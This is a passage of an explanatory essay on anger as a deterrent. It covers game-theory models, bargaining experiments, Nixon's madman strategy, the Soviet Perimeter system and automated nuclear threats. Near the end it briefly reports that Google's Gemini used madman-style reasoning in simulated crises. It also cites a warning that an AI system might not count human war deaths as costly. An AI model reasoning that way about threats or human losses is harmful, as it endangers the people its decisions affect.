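A quick temper can also attract attacks. Besides peace and submission, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides are unpredictable. The challenger is indifferent between attacking and not attacking only if the defender retaliates exactly 4/7 of the time, and the defender is indifferent about retaliating only at a certain level of frustration. That level is lower for a more irritable defender, which means that it must have expected attacks more often. When θ rises from 1/16 to 1/8, the probability that the challenger attacks rises from 3/8 to 5/8. Battigalli and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example. This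 equilibrium requires too precise a balance to be a good guide to real conflicts, but it shows that more anger doesn't always mean fewer attacks.

### What happens when the challenger cannot see the anger

Now suppose the challenger can't tell whether a defender is angry and would retaliate, or would give in. If the share of angry defenders is *s*, an attack brings the challenger 1 with probability *s* and 8 otherwise, an average of 8 − 7*s*. Peace brings 4, so attacking is worse on average only if *s* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent.

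If half of all defenders are angry, an attack is worth 4.5 on average, so the challenger attacks. Half of the attacks then lead to retaliation, which leaves both sides with 1, the worst result in the game. This happens because the challenger can't tell which defenders are angry. The retaliation may not last, since defenders who get used to attacks stop being surprised by them, and by the formula above even the angry ones then give in. So when the share of angry defenders is slightly below 4/7, all defenders can end up giving in.

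When more than 4/7 of defenders are angry, all defenders are safe, including the calm ones. This is a problem for the theory that anger evolved because it deters. If challengers cannot see who is angry, whether they attack depends only on how common anger is in the population, not on the individual defender's temper. A calm defender therefore gets the same protection as an angry one, and it loses less when an attack does occur because it ends up with 2 instead of 1. If challengers attack even occasionally by mistake, calm defenders will do slightly better on average and become more common, until the share of angry ones falls to 4/7 and deterrence breaks down.

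Economists have studied this problem more generally by modeling how preferences evolve. In the approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, people act on their preferences, which spread or die out depending on the material payoffs they bring. People who enjoy revenge will take it, but the taste for revenge becomes more common only if they end up better off. Visible anger meets this test in the deterrence game because challengers avoid angry defenders, who get 6, and attack calm ones, who get 2.

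Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that when people can see each other's preferences, evolution can settle only on efficient outcomes. When they cannot, it can settle only on outcomes that purely selfish players could also sustain, namely Nash equilibria. Peace backed by a threat is such an equilibrium, so deterrence in our game is a borderline case. Hidden anger can coexist with peace for a while, but it gives the angry person no advantage that would keep it common.

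Anger can benefit a defender even if challengers often fail to recognize it. Suppose angry defenders are still rare and always retaliate, and a challenger recognizes a defender's temper one time in four and otherwise attacks. An angry defender then gets 6 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 2.25, while a calm defender gets 2. With these payoffs, anger benefits the defender if recognition succeeds more than one time in five. If retaliation were more destructive and left the defender with −10 instead of 1, recognition would have to succeed more than three times in four. So a temper that helps in a village quarrel may not help in a more destructive war between states, even if opponents recognize it equally often.

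Battigalli and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in two-player games like this one, an anger-prone defender never does worse materially than a selfish one if the challenger knows the defender's temper. They think it is reasonable to assume such knowledge when people know each other well or meet face to face, but many encounters between governments meet neither condition. The result also fails when there is more than one possible victim. In another of their examples, one player's temper leads the player who moves first to make a choice that leaves a third player worse off. A country with a frightening reputation may likewise make itself safer partly by making calmer neighbors less safe.

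Past behavior is an imperfect substitute for seeing anger directly. In Schnakenberg and Wayne's model of conflict between groups, from *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, a group may be aggressive because it is angry or because of what it believes the other group wants. An observer who sees a country retaliate may not know which motive was behind it, and so may not know whether the country would retaliate even when doing so made no sense.

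If visible anger deters challengers, a calm defender who can imitate it gets the same protection without ever having to retaliate. As more defenders do this, challengers have less reason to take any display seriously. Frank answers that genuine emotion produces signs that are hard to control, such as a flushed face or a change in the voice. Experiments have to determine how well people read these signs, but the theory holds only if people read them better than chance and the signs are hard to fake.

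Anger can also fade, which makes it a less reliable guarantee. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, compare a suicide bomber who acts from outrage with one who has recorded a video announcing the attack. The outraged bomber may falter at the last moment. The one who recorded the video would disgrace himself and his family by backing out, whatever he feels by then. They conclude that commitments backed by outside penalties are more reliable signals than those that depend on a state of mind. Schelling gives the military example of a small force placed where it cannot escape. Its presence makes full resistance more likely, and the enemy can see the troops without having to guess how anyone feels.

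### Does the theory make sense?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, accept that Frank noticed something real but reject his explanation of it. They argue that he has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization". A constrained maximizer pursues her own interest but has a disposition to pass up some gains, for example by keeping a promise to a trustworthy partner when breaking it would pay more. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the economist Ken Binmore that this idea is incoherent.

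The objection depends on the meaning of payoffs, which in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If a defender retaliates although the table gives it 2 for giving in and 1 for retaliating, either it made a mistake or the numbers do not describe what it wants. A defender that prefers to give in, is free to do so and understands the situation cannot rationally retaliate.

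The best reply is to separate material payoffs, which measure what happens to the defender, from utility, which measures what it wants at the moment of choice. With a θ of 1/8, an angry defender that retaliates ends up with 1 instead of 2 in material terms, but its utility is 0.5 from retaliating and −2 from giving in. It retaliates because it most wants to, so nothing is constraining it. Battigalli and colleagues use this distinction, as do Güth and Yaari. This approach means dropping the idea that anger restrains a calculating self within the same person, but it keeps the main claim, that people who want revenge can end up better off than people who do not.

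Fessler and Quintelier also object to calling emotions commitment devices. They reserve the term for deliberate actions that make a commitment hold, because otherwise we would have to split a person into a strategist who benefits from the anger and another self who feels it. On the broader definition used here, anger counts as a commitment device because of what it makes people do. If evolution or upbringing favored the tendency to get angry, no inner strategist is needed to choose it.

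Part of Ross and Dumouchel's objection still holds. Frank also wanted emotions to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If guilt makes both players prefer to cooperate as long as the other does, they are playing an assurance game instead, in which each needs only to be confident that the other will cooperate. Ross and Dumouchel conclude that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. The deterrence game is neither, but their reasoning helps to explain it. Anger changes a defender's preferences rather than making it act against them, and a challenger that sees the anger can tell which game it is about to play.

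They go further and deny that emotions are inner states at all. In their view, emotions are social signals whose meaning comes from cultural conventions. This is harder to accept for deterrence, because although a signal can prevent an attack, something still has to make the defender retaliate if it fails. A convention about what angry faces mean will not do that by itself.

A convention about what angry people must do might make their threats credible. In a culture of honor, a man who rages at an insult and then does nothing loses standing, so he may have to carry out his threat even after he has calmed down. His neighbors then have reason to take his display of anger seriously even if they don't know what he feels.

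## Whether anger deters in practice

Anger protects people only if potential attackers can tell who would retaliate and then avoid attacking them. Experimenters have tested both conditions with small sums of money, and political scientists have looked for similar effects among governments.

### Reading a stranger's face

To test whether people can tell in advance who will take revenge, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, photographed 131 students in Tilburg, the Netherlands, before telling them what they would be doing. The students then played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer could offer each of them either €5 or €2 out of €9, and refusing the offer left both players with nothing. All 62 students offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 offered €2, 20 refused, giving up €2 to deprive the proposer of €7.

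In Amsterdam, 304 other people looked at pairs of students who had received the low offer, one who had accepted it and one who had refused. They earned money for picking out the refuser. With photographs, they were right 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, a statistically significant but small difference. The published version of *Predictably Angry* (2018) reports that observers did 10 percent better than guessing, or about five percentage points.

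The observers were right only 51.7 percent of the time when they watched short silent videos, which could easily be chance, even though the videos should have given them more information. In some of the videos, the students acted out anger on request. Face-reading software rated the students who later refused the low offer as no angrier in these performances than those who accepted it, so the displays of anger did not indicate who would retaliate.

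Observers judging photographs did better, at about 62 percent, when the refuser was one of the seven the researchers classed as angriest. But the software had measured only 25 students' reactions to the low offer, and the refusers among them were not reliably angrier than the others. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated the other students' anger mainly from facial asymmetry, because it had correlated with anger among the 25. The observers may have responded to asymmetry rather than anger, since someone who always chose the more asymmetrical face would have been right 69 percent of the time.

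An accuracy of 55 percent would not have protected the angry students from low offers. A proposer who cares only about money should make the low offer unless the chance of refusal exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. In Tilburg it was 29 percent. If proposers could judge a single face as well as the observers judged pairs, a student who looked like a refuser would refuse about 33 percent of the time, so the low offer would still earn more on average.

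However, judging temper from neutral photographs of strangers is hard. Governments can study a foreign leader's speeches and decisions for years, so they may judge that leader's temper with much better than 55 percent accuracy.

### Giving way to an angry face

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether seeing anger makes people yield. Participants played an online ultimatum game for $1. Before making an offer, they read a demand from the other player and watched a short clip of that player's face. An actress played the other player in every clip, looking either angry or neutral, and the demand was for either 50 or 70 cents. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people took part.

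When the actress demanded 50 cents, her expression made no difference to what participants offered. People often refuse less than half, so her threat to do so was believable without anger. When she demanded 70 cents, participants offered more if she looked angry. To carry out this threat, she would have had to reject an offer of 50 or 60 cents, and her anger seems to have made that easier to believe.

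Related experiments support this explanation. In a game described in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), participants had to decide whether a scout was telling the truth about approaching warriors. When the scout looked frightened, 39 percent believed the warning, compared with 25 percent when she looked neutral. A frightened face did not reliably help a merchant who claimed there was nothing to worry about. So the expression seems to have made a claim of danger more believable, rather than making people more trusting in general.

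But the actress was only posing as angry, and Reed said the team was surprised that this worked although it was "literally faked". This is a problem for Frank's theory, which requires signs of anger to be hard to fake. Participants also offered more after seeing an angry face when they believed it belonged to a "typical responder" instead of their own partner. Part of the effect may therefore come from participants changing their idea of what people in general would refuse, rather than from reading one person's intentions.

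Other studies disagree about whether looking angry helps in bargaining. In *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, proposers offered less to people with angry or disgusted faces than to people with neutral ones, and offered most to people who looked happy. But *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* cites a modified ultimatum game in which angry opponents received fairer offers than happy ones. Anger may help when it supports a demand the other side might otherwise doubt, but hurt when it only makes someone unpleasant to deal with. This conjecture fits the results for the demands for 50 and 70 cents.

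### Threats that people often did not carry out

*Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) examined whether people carry out their threats. The 294 participants played a game in which one player shares or grabs and the other can punish a grab by leaving both with nothing. Each session had 20 rounds, and the payoffs varied. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message.

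Allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 percent. In the version where the first player gets $7 by sharing and $17 by grabbing, the rate rose from 35 to 63 percent. This is good evidence that words can deter, because the players did not choose whether their session allowed messages.

There is less evidence that a threat commits the person who makes it. After a grab, second players punished about 30 percent of the time whether or not their session allowed messages. In the basic form of the game, those who threatened to punish did so 43 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who wrote something else. But players chose what to write, and those who already meant to punish had more reason to say so, so the threats may have revealed an intention without strengthening it.

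First players also overestimated the danger, so the messages deterred partly because people believed bluffs. In the basic game, allowing messages raised first players' average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41 to 60 percent, while second players' plans to punish rose only from 38 to 45 percent. In the $7 and $17 version with messages, first players who grabbed were punished 31 percent of the time and earned about $11.75 on average, compared with $7 for sharing.

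It is also uncertain whether those who did punish acted from anger. Second players who had expected the first player to share were more likely to punish a grab, as the frustration model predicts. But some may have punished because they had threatened to and wanted to keep their word. That motive did not seem strong in an earlier experiment cited by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people carried out only one of the five threats they could have.

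### Angry leaders

In *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, Yoon (2024) looked for the same effect among governments. He rated the anger and threats in leaders' public speeches during crises between 1946 and 1996, and found that threats were more effective when leaders expressed more anger. Differences in expressed anger might explain why the same country's threats work at some times and not at others. Iraq ignored American threats over Kuwait in 1990 but believed them in 1994, although the United States was a powerful democracy in both years.

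The speeches alone cannot show that anger made the difference. A leader who cares deeply about a dispute may both sound angrier and be readier to fight, and the opponent may know of that readiness from troop movements or private talks. Yoon therefore also ran survey experiments that randomly varied the leader's anger. Participants thought an angry foreign leader was more willing to use force, largely because they believed the leader cared less about losses from fighting. In another experiment, a leader's anger made the domestic public more concerned about the country's reputation, which could give the leader a reason to carry out a threat even after calming down.

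These experiments avoid the problem with the speeches, but participants lose nothing if they misjudge an imaginary leader. The effect may also depend on who is angry. Roseanne McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) cites research by Seanon Wong on the Berlin crisis, which suggests that anger can influence opponents when a usually stoic leader shows it. If so, a leader who is often angry will gain less from it.

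### Revenge and the nuclear second strike

If a nuclear attack destroyed most of a country, launching its surviving missiles could not win the war or undo the damage. In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi argue that the threat to launch them is believable anyway, because everyone knows how badly people want revenge. They think this knowledge underlies nuclear deterrence.

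Their argument would explain how anger can deter attackers who cannot see it. In the deterrence game, challengers who could not tell which defenders were angry still held back when enough of them were. If nearly everyone would want revenge after a nuclear attack, an attacker can be deterred without knowing which leaders are vengeful or who will survive to order retaliation.

McDermott and her coauthors have reasonable evidence that people want revenge, including the brain studies and the comparison with apes described earlier, but they only infer that this desire would lead to a nuclear launch. They support the inference mainly by saying that few people doubt retaliation would follow, and with examples from conventional deterrence. One is stationing small forces in allied countries, where their deaths would create the emotional commitment to a war. Another is Barack Obama's "red line" against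 chemical weapons in Syria, which he did not enforce when the Syrian government crossed it. They suggest that such a threat may lack credibility when the act it forbids does not endanger the country making it.

Both examples fit the theory without testing it. A government that lost soldiers to an invasion might fight to protect its reputation or its other allies, even if nobody wanted revenge. Obama could have held back because he expected a strike on Syria to achieve little.

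No country with nuclear weapons has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody has seen what the survivors would do. The long absence of nuclear war does not show whether they would retaliate, because even a small chance of retaliation may deter an attacker. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if its victim did not respond but lose 1,000 if it did. With a 2 percent chance of retaliation, the attack is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10. The attacker would therefore hold back even if it thought revenge very unlikely.

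Governments have also given field commanders authority to launch and built systems for automatic retaliation. McDermott and her coauthors consider these measures psychologically redundant. A surviving officer could want revenge and still lack the authority or the means to launch, so the precautions make sense even if the desire for revenge is universal. They do not necessarily show that officials doubted survivors would want revenge.

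Revenge deters only an attacker who expects the victim to know whom to blame. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a terrorist group with a nuclear device might escape retaliation by scattering across borders. The wish for revenge would then not prevent the attack, and it might lead the victim into a war with someone else, since people often hold a whole group responsible for the acts of a few members.

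### Nixon's "madman" strategy

A leader who threatens nuclear war over a lesser dispute cannot count on the other side to expect revenge, because nobody has done him an injury on that scale. Richard Nixon hoped to make up for this by seeming like a madman. He told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was "obsessed about Communism", that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Ho died in 1969 without making peace, and the two governments did not sign an agreement in Paris until January 1973.

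The idea that madness can make a threat believable is older than Nixon, and Google's language model Gemini has since used similar reasoning in simulated crises. In a 1959 lecture, the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two ways this could work. A blackmailer might be so unpredictable that he seemed "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he might be entirely predictable but want unusual things, such as total victory whatever the consequences. Ellsberg later said he had meant to warn Americans about their adversaries, not to recommend the tactic.

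McManus reports research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Nixon's failure is therefore evidence that a sane leader has trouble passing for a mad one, but it doesn't show how the North Vietnamese would have responded to a president they really thought was mad.

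Talking publicly about the madman tactic probably makes it harder to use. Donald Trump has praised unpredictability, and at a dinner in 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong Un's problem. According to an article from Tufts University, he probably can't play the part effectively in his second term, partly because his attempts at coercion in his first term achieved little.

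### Does a reputation for madness help?

McManus argues that whether apparent madness deters opponents depends on the kind of madness they perceive. She distinguishes leaders who weigh consequences but have extreme aims from leaders who do not weigh consequences at all. Either kind of madness may affect everything a leader does or only how the leader handles certain issues. She studied one leader of each type.

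| How opponents saw the leader | Only on certain issues | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences but has extreme aims | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| Does not weigh consequences | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

She expects leaders to gain most if they seem to have extreme aims on a single issue. In 1938, many British and French officials believed that Hitler would fight to bring Germans into one state but wanted little beyond that, so they thought handing over the German-speaking Sudetenland might keep the peace. They stopped believing this when he took Prague the following March, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

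Anger at a particular wrong resembles this type. An angry government may accept heavy losses to punish one offense, but its neighbors can stay safe by not committing it. Four cases are too few to show that leaders of this type do better in general, and McManus acknowledges that other factors affected the outcomes.

McManus had more data in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), which used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. She later found a coding error and published corrected results in 2020. They cover 62,384 observations of whether one leader's country started a militarized dispute with another's, and 759 disputes that had already begun.

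Leaders with a reputation for madness did not deter attacks. In her data, the average chance that a country is the target of a new dispute with a particular rival is about 0.7 percent. For a country at that average, her estimates imply that the chance rises to about 1.1 percent if its leader has a slight reputation for madness, and to about 6 percent if the reputation is strong.

A strong reputation for madness did not help leaders who started disputes either. If the targets of ordinary leaders responded with military action 42 percent of the time, the targets of these leaders would do so about 59 percent of the time. This estimate rests on only about 14 disputes. A slight reputation did help when the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

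Leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to respond with military action when other countries started disputes with them. Their estimated likelihood of doing so is about 22 percent, compared with the same baseline of 42 percent. So an opponent who took the reputation to mean certain retaliation would often have been wrong. These leaders may have responded less often partly because some faced much stronger enemies, as Saddam Hussein did in the United States.

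Saddam appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most affected the estimates of who starts disputes. Journalists may call a leader mad because their own country is in conflict with him. The higher risk of attack remained when McManus excluded American news sources, but a leader who threatens his neighbors might be both attacked and called mad without either causing the other.

McManus suggests that mad leaders have the same commitment problem as the defender with extreme hatred in the previous section, because others don't trust them to keep the peace. Her evidence is mixed. In disputes that had already begun, a strong reputation for madness did more harm to leaders with greater military power, who would be more dangerous if they broke their word. But in her analysis of who became a target in the first place, the reputation did more harm to leaders of weaker countries.

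These results do not contradict McDermott and her coauthors, whose argument requires only that people want revenge after a terrible injury. A government could expect nuclear retaliation even from an opponent it considers sane. If it considers the opponent mad, it also fears an unprovoked attack, and that fear is unnecessary for deterrence and seems to weaken it.

### The price of false alarms

An angry government may also go to war over an attack that never happened. The battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor in 1898, when many Americans already wanted to drive Spain out of Cuba. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* recounts that no direct evidence of Spanish responsibility emerged, but that the explosion helped push the United States into war. President William McKinley later blamed "the inflamed state of public opinion" and a Congress he could no longer hold back. American trade with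 Cuba and sympathy for the Cubans also contributed.

We can compare this cost with what anger saves. In the deterrence game, submission cost the defender 4 and war cost it 5. Suppose a neighbor has a chance to attack in 10 percent of years. It always takes this chance against a calm defender, who submits. An angry defender suffers attacks in only 1 percent of years, but responds to each with war. It also goes to war over false alarms in a fraction *f* of years. The average losses per year are:

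- for the calm defender, 0.10 × 4 = 0.40
- for the angry defender, 0.01 × 5 + *f* × 5 = 0.05 + 5*f*

The two are equal when *f* is 0.07. Anger therefore does more harm than it prevents if false alarms lead to war in more than 7 percent of years, or more than about once every 14 years.

Most governments could probably stay below that limit, but it is high only because war is little worse than submission in this example. If the defender loses 16 in a war, the angry defender loses 0.16 + 16*f* a year, and the limit falls to 1.5 percent of years, or about once every 67 years. If it loses 40, real attacks alone bring its losses to 0.40 a year, so anger saves nothing even without false alarms. A nuclear war would be far worse than that, so anger would help a nuclear power only if it prevented almost every attack and almost never led to war over a false alarm.

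The example also assumes that a calm defender has no other protection. A government whose forces can stop an invasion loses less by staying calm, so it takes fewer false alarms to make anger not worthwhile. But a calm defender that gives in every time may invite more attacks than the 10 percent assumed above, and then it would take more false alarms.

A government can reduce false alarms by waiting for proof before it retaliates, though this may encourage attackers who hope to escape blame. Suppose false alarms lead to war in 8 percent of years. The angry defender then loses 0.45 a year, more than the calm one. If waiting for proof cuts that figure to 2 percent but lets real attacks rise to 3 percent, the loss falls to 0.25. But an angry public may not allow the government to wait. McKinley tried and failed to restrain Congress and the public in 1898.

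## What an agent without emotions would lose and keep

An agent without anger could have waited to learn why the *Maine* exploded. To see what else would change, we can consider an agent that has aims and beliefs, always chooses the action that best serves its aims, and has no emotions or anything that functions like them. Real AI systems may be very different, but this idealized case separates the causes of war that depend on emotion from those that do not.

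### Causes of war that would disappear

An agent without emotions would not want revenge for its own sake. In the opening example, *r*, the value that B put on hurting A, would be zero, and the bargaining range would return to its full width. If a neighbor's border guard shot a farmer, the agent would treat the shooting as evidence of what the neighbor might do next. It might still punish the neighbor, but only if it expected punishment to prevent further harm.

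An agent without emotions would also avoid some errors of judgment. Pride can make a government overestimate its chance of winning, and fear can make it overestimate the chance of an attack. The agent could still be wrong because of poor information or a rival's deception, but strong feelings would not make its mistakes worse.

Both gains depend on whom the agent serves. If a vengeful government instructs it to make an enemy suffer, the instruction reintroduces *r*. Blattman expects bureaucracies to filter out hot anger before it becomes policy, but a system that faithfully carries out such an instruction does not do this.

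### Causes of war that would remain

Striking first is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack exceeds the threshold *c*/*L*, and an agent can make that comparison without fear. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Soviet officials reasoning this way. General Gelii Batenin said that if his side had detected NATO preparing a nuclear launch, it would have wanted to launch first. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that well-informed leaders favored preemption because they doubted that Soviet missiles and communications could survive an American attack and respond effectively. These men may well have been afraid. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all the Soviet interviewees had thought the United States was preparing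 a first strike. But a calm officer with the same beliefs would have reached the same conclusion. Two emotionless players in the button game who expected each other to press would also both be right to press.

A rival's growth would also still be a reason to fight. In the disputed territory example, the declining state gained by fighting even though it felt nothing. Renshon and colleagues found that agitation makes people worse at this kind of reasoning, so an agent without emotions might be more likely than a human leader to see the case for a preventive war.

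Reputation would matter to the agent for as long as it was useful. In the deterrence game, a defender who retaliates gets 1 instead of 2. If this persuades a later challenger to stay away, the defender gets 6 in that encounter instead of 2. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile when it has more than a one in four chance of preventing a later attack. The agent would give way if it could do so in secret or expected no further challenge, while a person with a sense of honor might still refuse.

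This makes its reputation fragile. Suppose everyone knows that exactly ten challengers will come, one after another, and that the defender feels nothing. It will give in to the tenth, because no later challengers are left to deter. Retaliating against the ninth cannot change that, so it will give in to the ninth as well, and by the same reasoning to all the others. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. This reasoning fails if nobody knows which challenger will be the last, or if challengers suspect that the defender might be vengeful. An emotionless agent can therefore benefit when others doubt that it is emotionless.

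Whether status matters to an agent depends on what its designers built it to want. If it has no interest in rank, it loses only the disputed thing by backing down and avoids the loss of 15 that B suffered by losing face. But an instruction to keep one country the most powerful in the world is a status motive even if nobody feels pride, because another country can gain that position only if the first loses it. An agent that serves a proud public would also have to count that public's humiliation as a loss.

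The agent would also lack the restraint of dread. Burr and Savranskaya report that during a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when he had to push a button and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise. An emotionless agent does not need this dread if its aims give enough weight to the people who would die. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) warns that a war costly to humans might not be costly by an AI system's own standards. If A in the opening example stops counting its losses, war is worth 60 to it instead of 50, and half of the bargaining range disappears.

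### What deterrence needs in place of anger

An agent without anger would still fight whenever fighting served its aims. But when retaliation comes too late to recover anything, as in the deterrence game, the defender needs something else to make it retaliate. For deterrence to work, the challenger must be able to see this substitute, just as it had to see anger. Governments and theorists have proposed several substitutes, which differ mainly in how hard they are to verify.

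### Automatic retaliation and the Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the best-known example, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership. It was designed to treat a lost link as a sign that the leaders were dead, and to pass the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. Command missiles would then fly over the country and radio launch orders to the weapons that had survived.

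So a person still made the final decision. Soviet engineers designed a version without one, but witnesses disagree about whether the military ever deployed it. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger and two of his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it and it "was never realized." General Andrian Danilevich said the military had considered such systems too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the trigger was in place but the military would activate it only in a crisis. Surikov's account is somewhat more credible because he had little reason to deny that his own design succeeded.

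Perimeter could not frighten an enemy who had never heard of it. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) notes that the Soviet military did not tell even its own arms negotiators about the system. The military kept it secret partly because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Automatic retaliation deters only an enemy who believes that the machine exists, that it is on and that nobody will turn it off, but the details that would prove this may also help the enemy defeat it.

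The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people involved with the system, gives another reason for the secrecy. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes him as saying that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves." Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if they died. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, told Thompson (2009) that it was meant to prevent a tragic mistake.

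Yarynich had reason to present the system favorably, but the argument is sound. Surikov's leaders wanted to strike first because they doubted that they could retaliate after an attack. Leaders who are sure they can retaliate feel much less of that pressure, even if the enemy doesn't know they can. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident states are that their weapons would survive an attack, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways.

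### Does automation make a nuclear threat more credible?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. A leader who threatens nuclear war against a nuclear power is probably bluffing, because following through would be suicidal. A computer launches when its launch conditions are met, even if launching is irrational, unless someone has programmed it to consider the consequences.

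Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, AI systems would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, participants also read that the system was on.

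Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they supported crossing it. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Study | Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
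| February 2024 | About 1,060 UK citizens | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | No difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It did not, perhaps because any nuclear threat, automated or not, already had most of these effects.

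The first study told participants outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the second study because it might have exaggerated the contrast. In the second study, the reduction in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant, but participants still believed more strongly that Russia would carry out the threat when it was automated.

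The Members of Parliament showed the opposite pattern. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but no more likely to believe Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or that they thought a new kind of threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Each member read both versions, in random order, and so could see what the researchers were comparing. That might have encouraged members to treat the two threats differently, but it would not explain why they did so on only one of the two questions.

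The results are good evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the British public. They are weaker evidence for the full theory, that automation makes people back down because they believe the threat. The second study found clear evidence only that automation made the threat more believable, and the third only that it made people more likely to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest."

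The experiments also leave out the hardest step, convincing an enemy that the system is on, because trusted intelligence agencies told participants that it was. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It is unlikely to show its enemies the source code, and if automated threats work, it has reason to say it has a system that it has not built. The claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or distrusted his own generals.

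The studies also did not compare a machine with an angry leader, so they cannot show whether automation replaces anger or does better than it. An owner can set a machine to respond to any trigger, not only to the wrongs that usually provoke anger. In the scenario, the owner was the invader, and automation helped him keep what he had taken.

### Delegation and public promises

A calm government could instead hand the decision to someone more willing to retaliate. In the deterrence game, retaliating leaves the defender worse off by 1, so a commander ordered to retaliate has reason to do it if he would lose more than that by disobeying. The enemy has to know the commander's orders and believe that the government cannot cancel them. Delegation still fails if the commander is too cautious to retaliate or so eager that he launches without a good reason.

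If an AI system left the last step to a human officer, as Perimeter did, the threat of retaliation would again depend on that officer's emotions. McDermott and colleagues would expect the officer to want revenge.

Staking a reputation in public works much like delegation, except that the penalty comes from an audience. A government that announces a threat loses credibility if it does nothing, and it will retaliate if it stands to lose more than 1. The audience must be able to see both the attack and the response, so an attacker can escape retaliation by acting secretly or leaving doubt about who was responsible. Someone must also suffer the loss of reputation. A person who breaks a promise can't easily escape that loss, but a government can replace an AI system that breaks one, so the system's threats are only as good as the government's reputation.

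### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs can make commitments that people cannot easily make, because one program can read another before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that can compare its own text with the text of the other player's program. For example, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and cheats otherwise.

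Both programs then cooperate. If a player submits anything else, the other program cheats, and that player gets at most the payoff from mutual cheating, which is less than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. If one player submits a different program, the others punish that player, and they can do so without anger because nobody reconsiders the punishment when the time comes.

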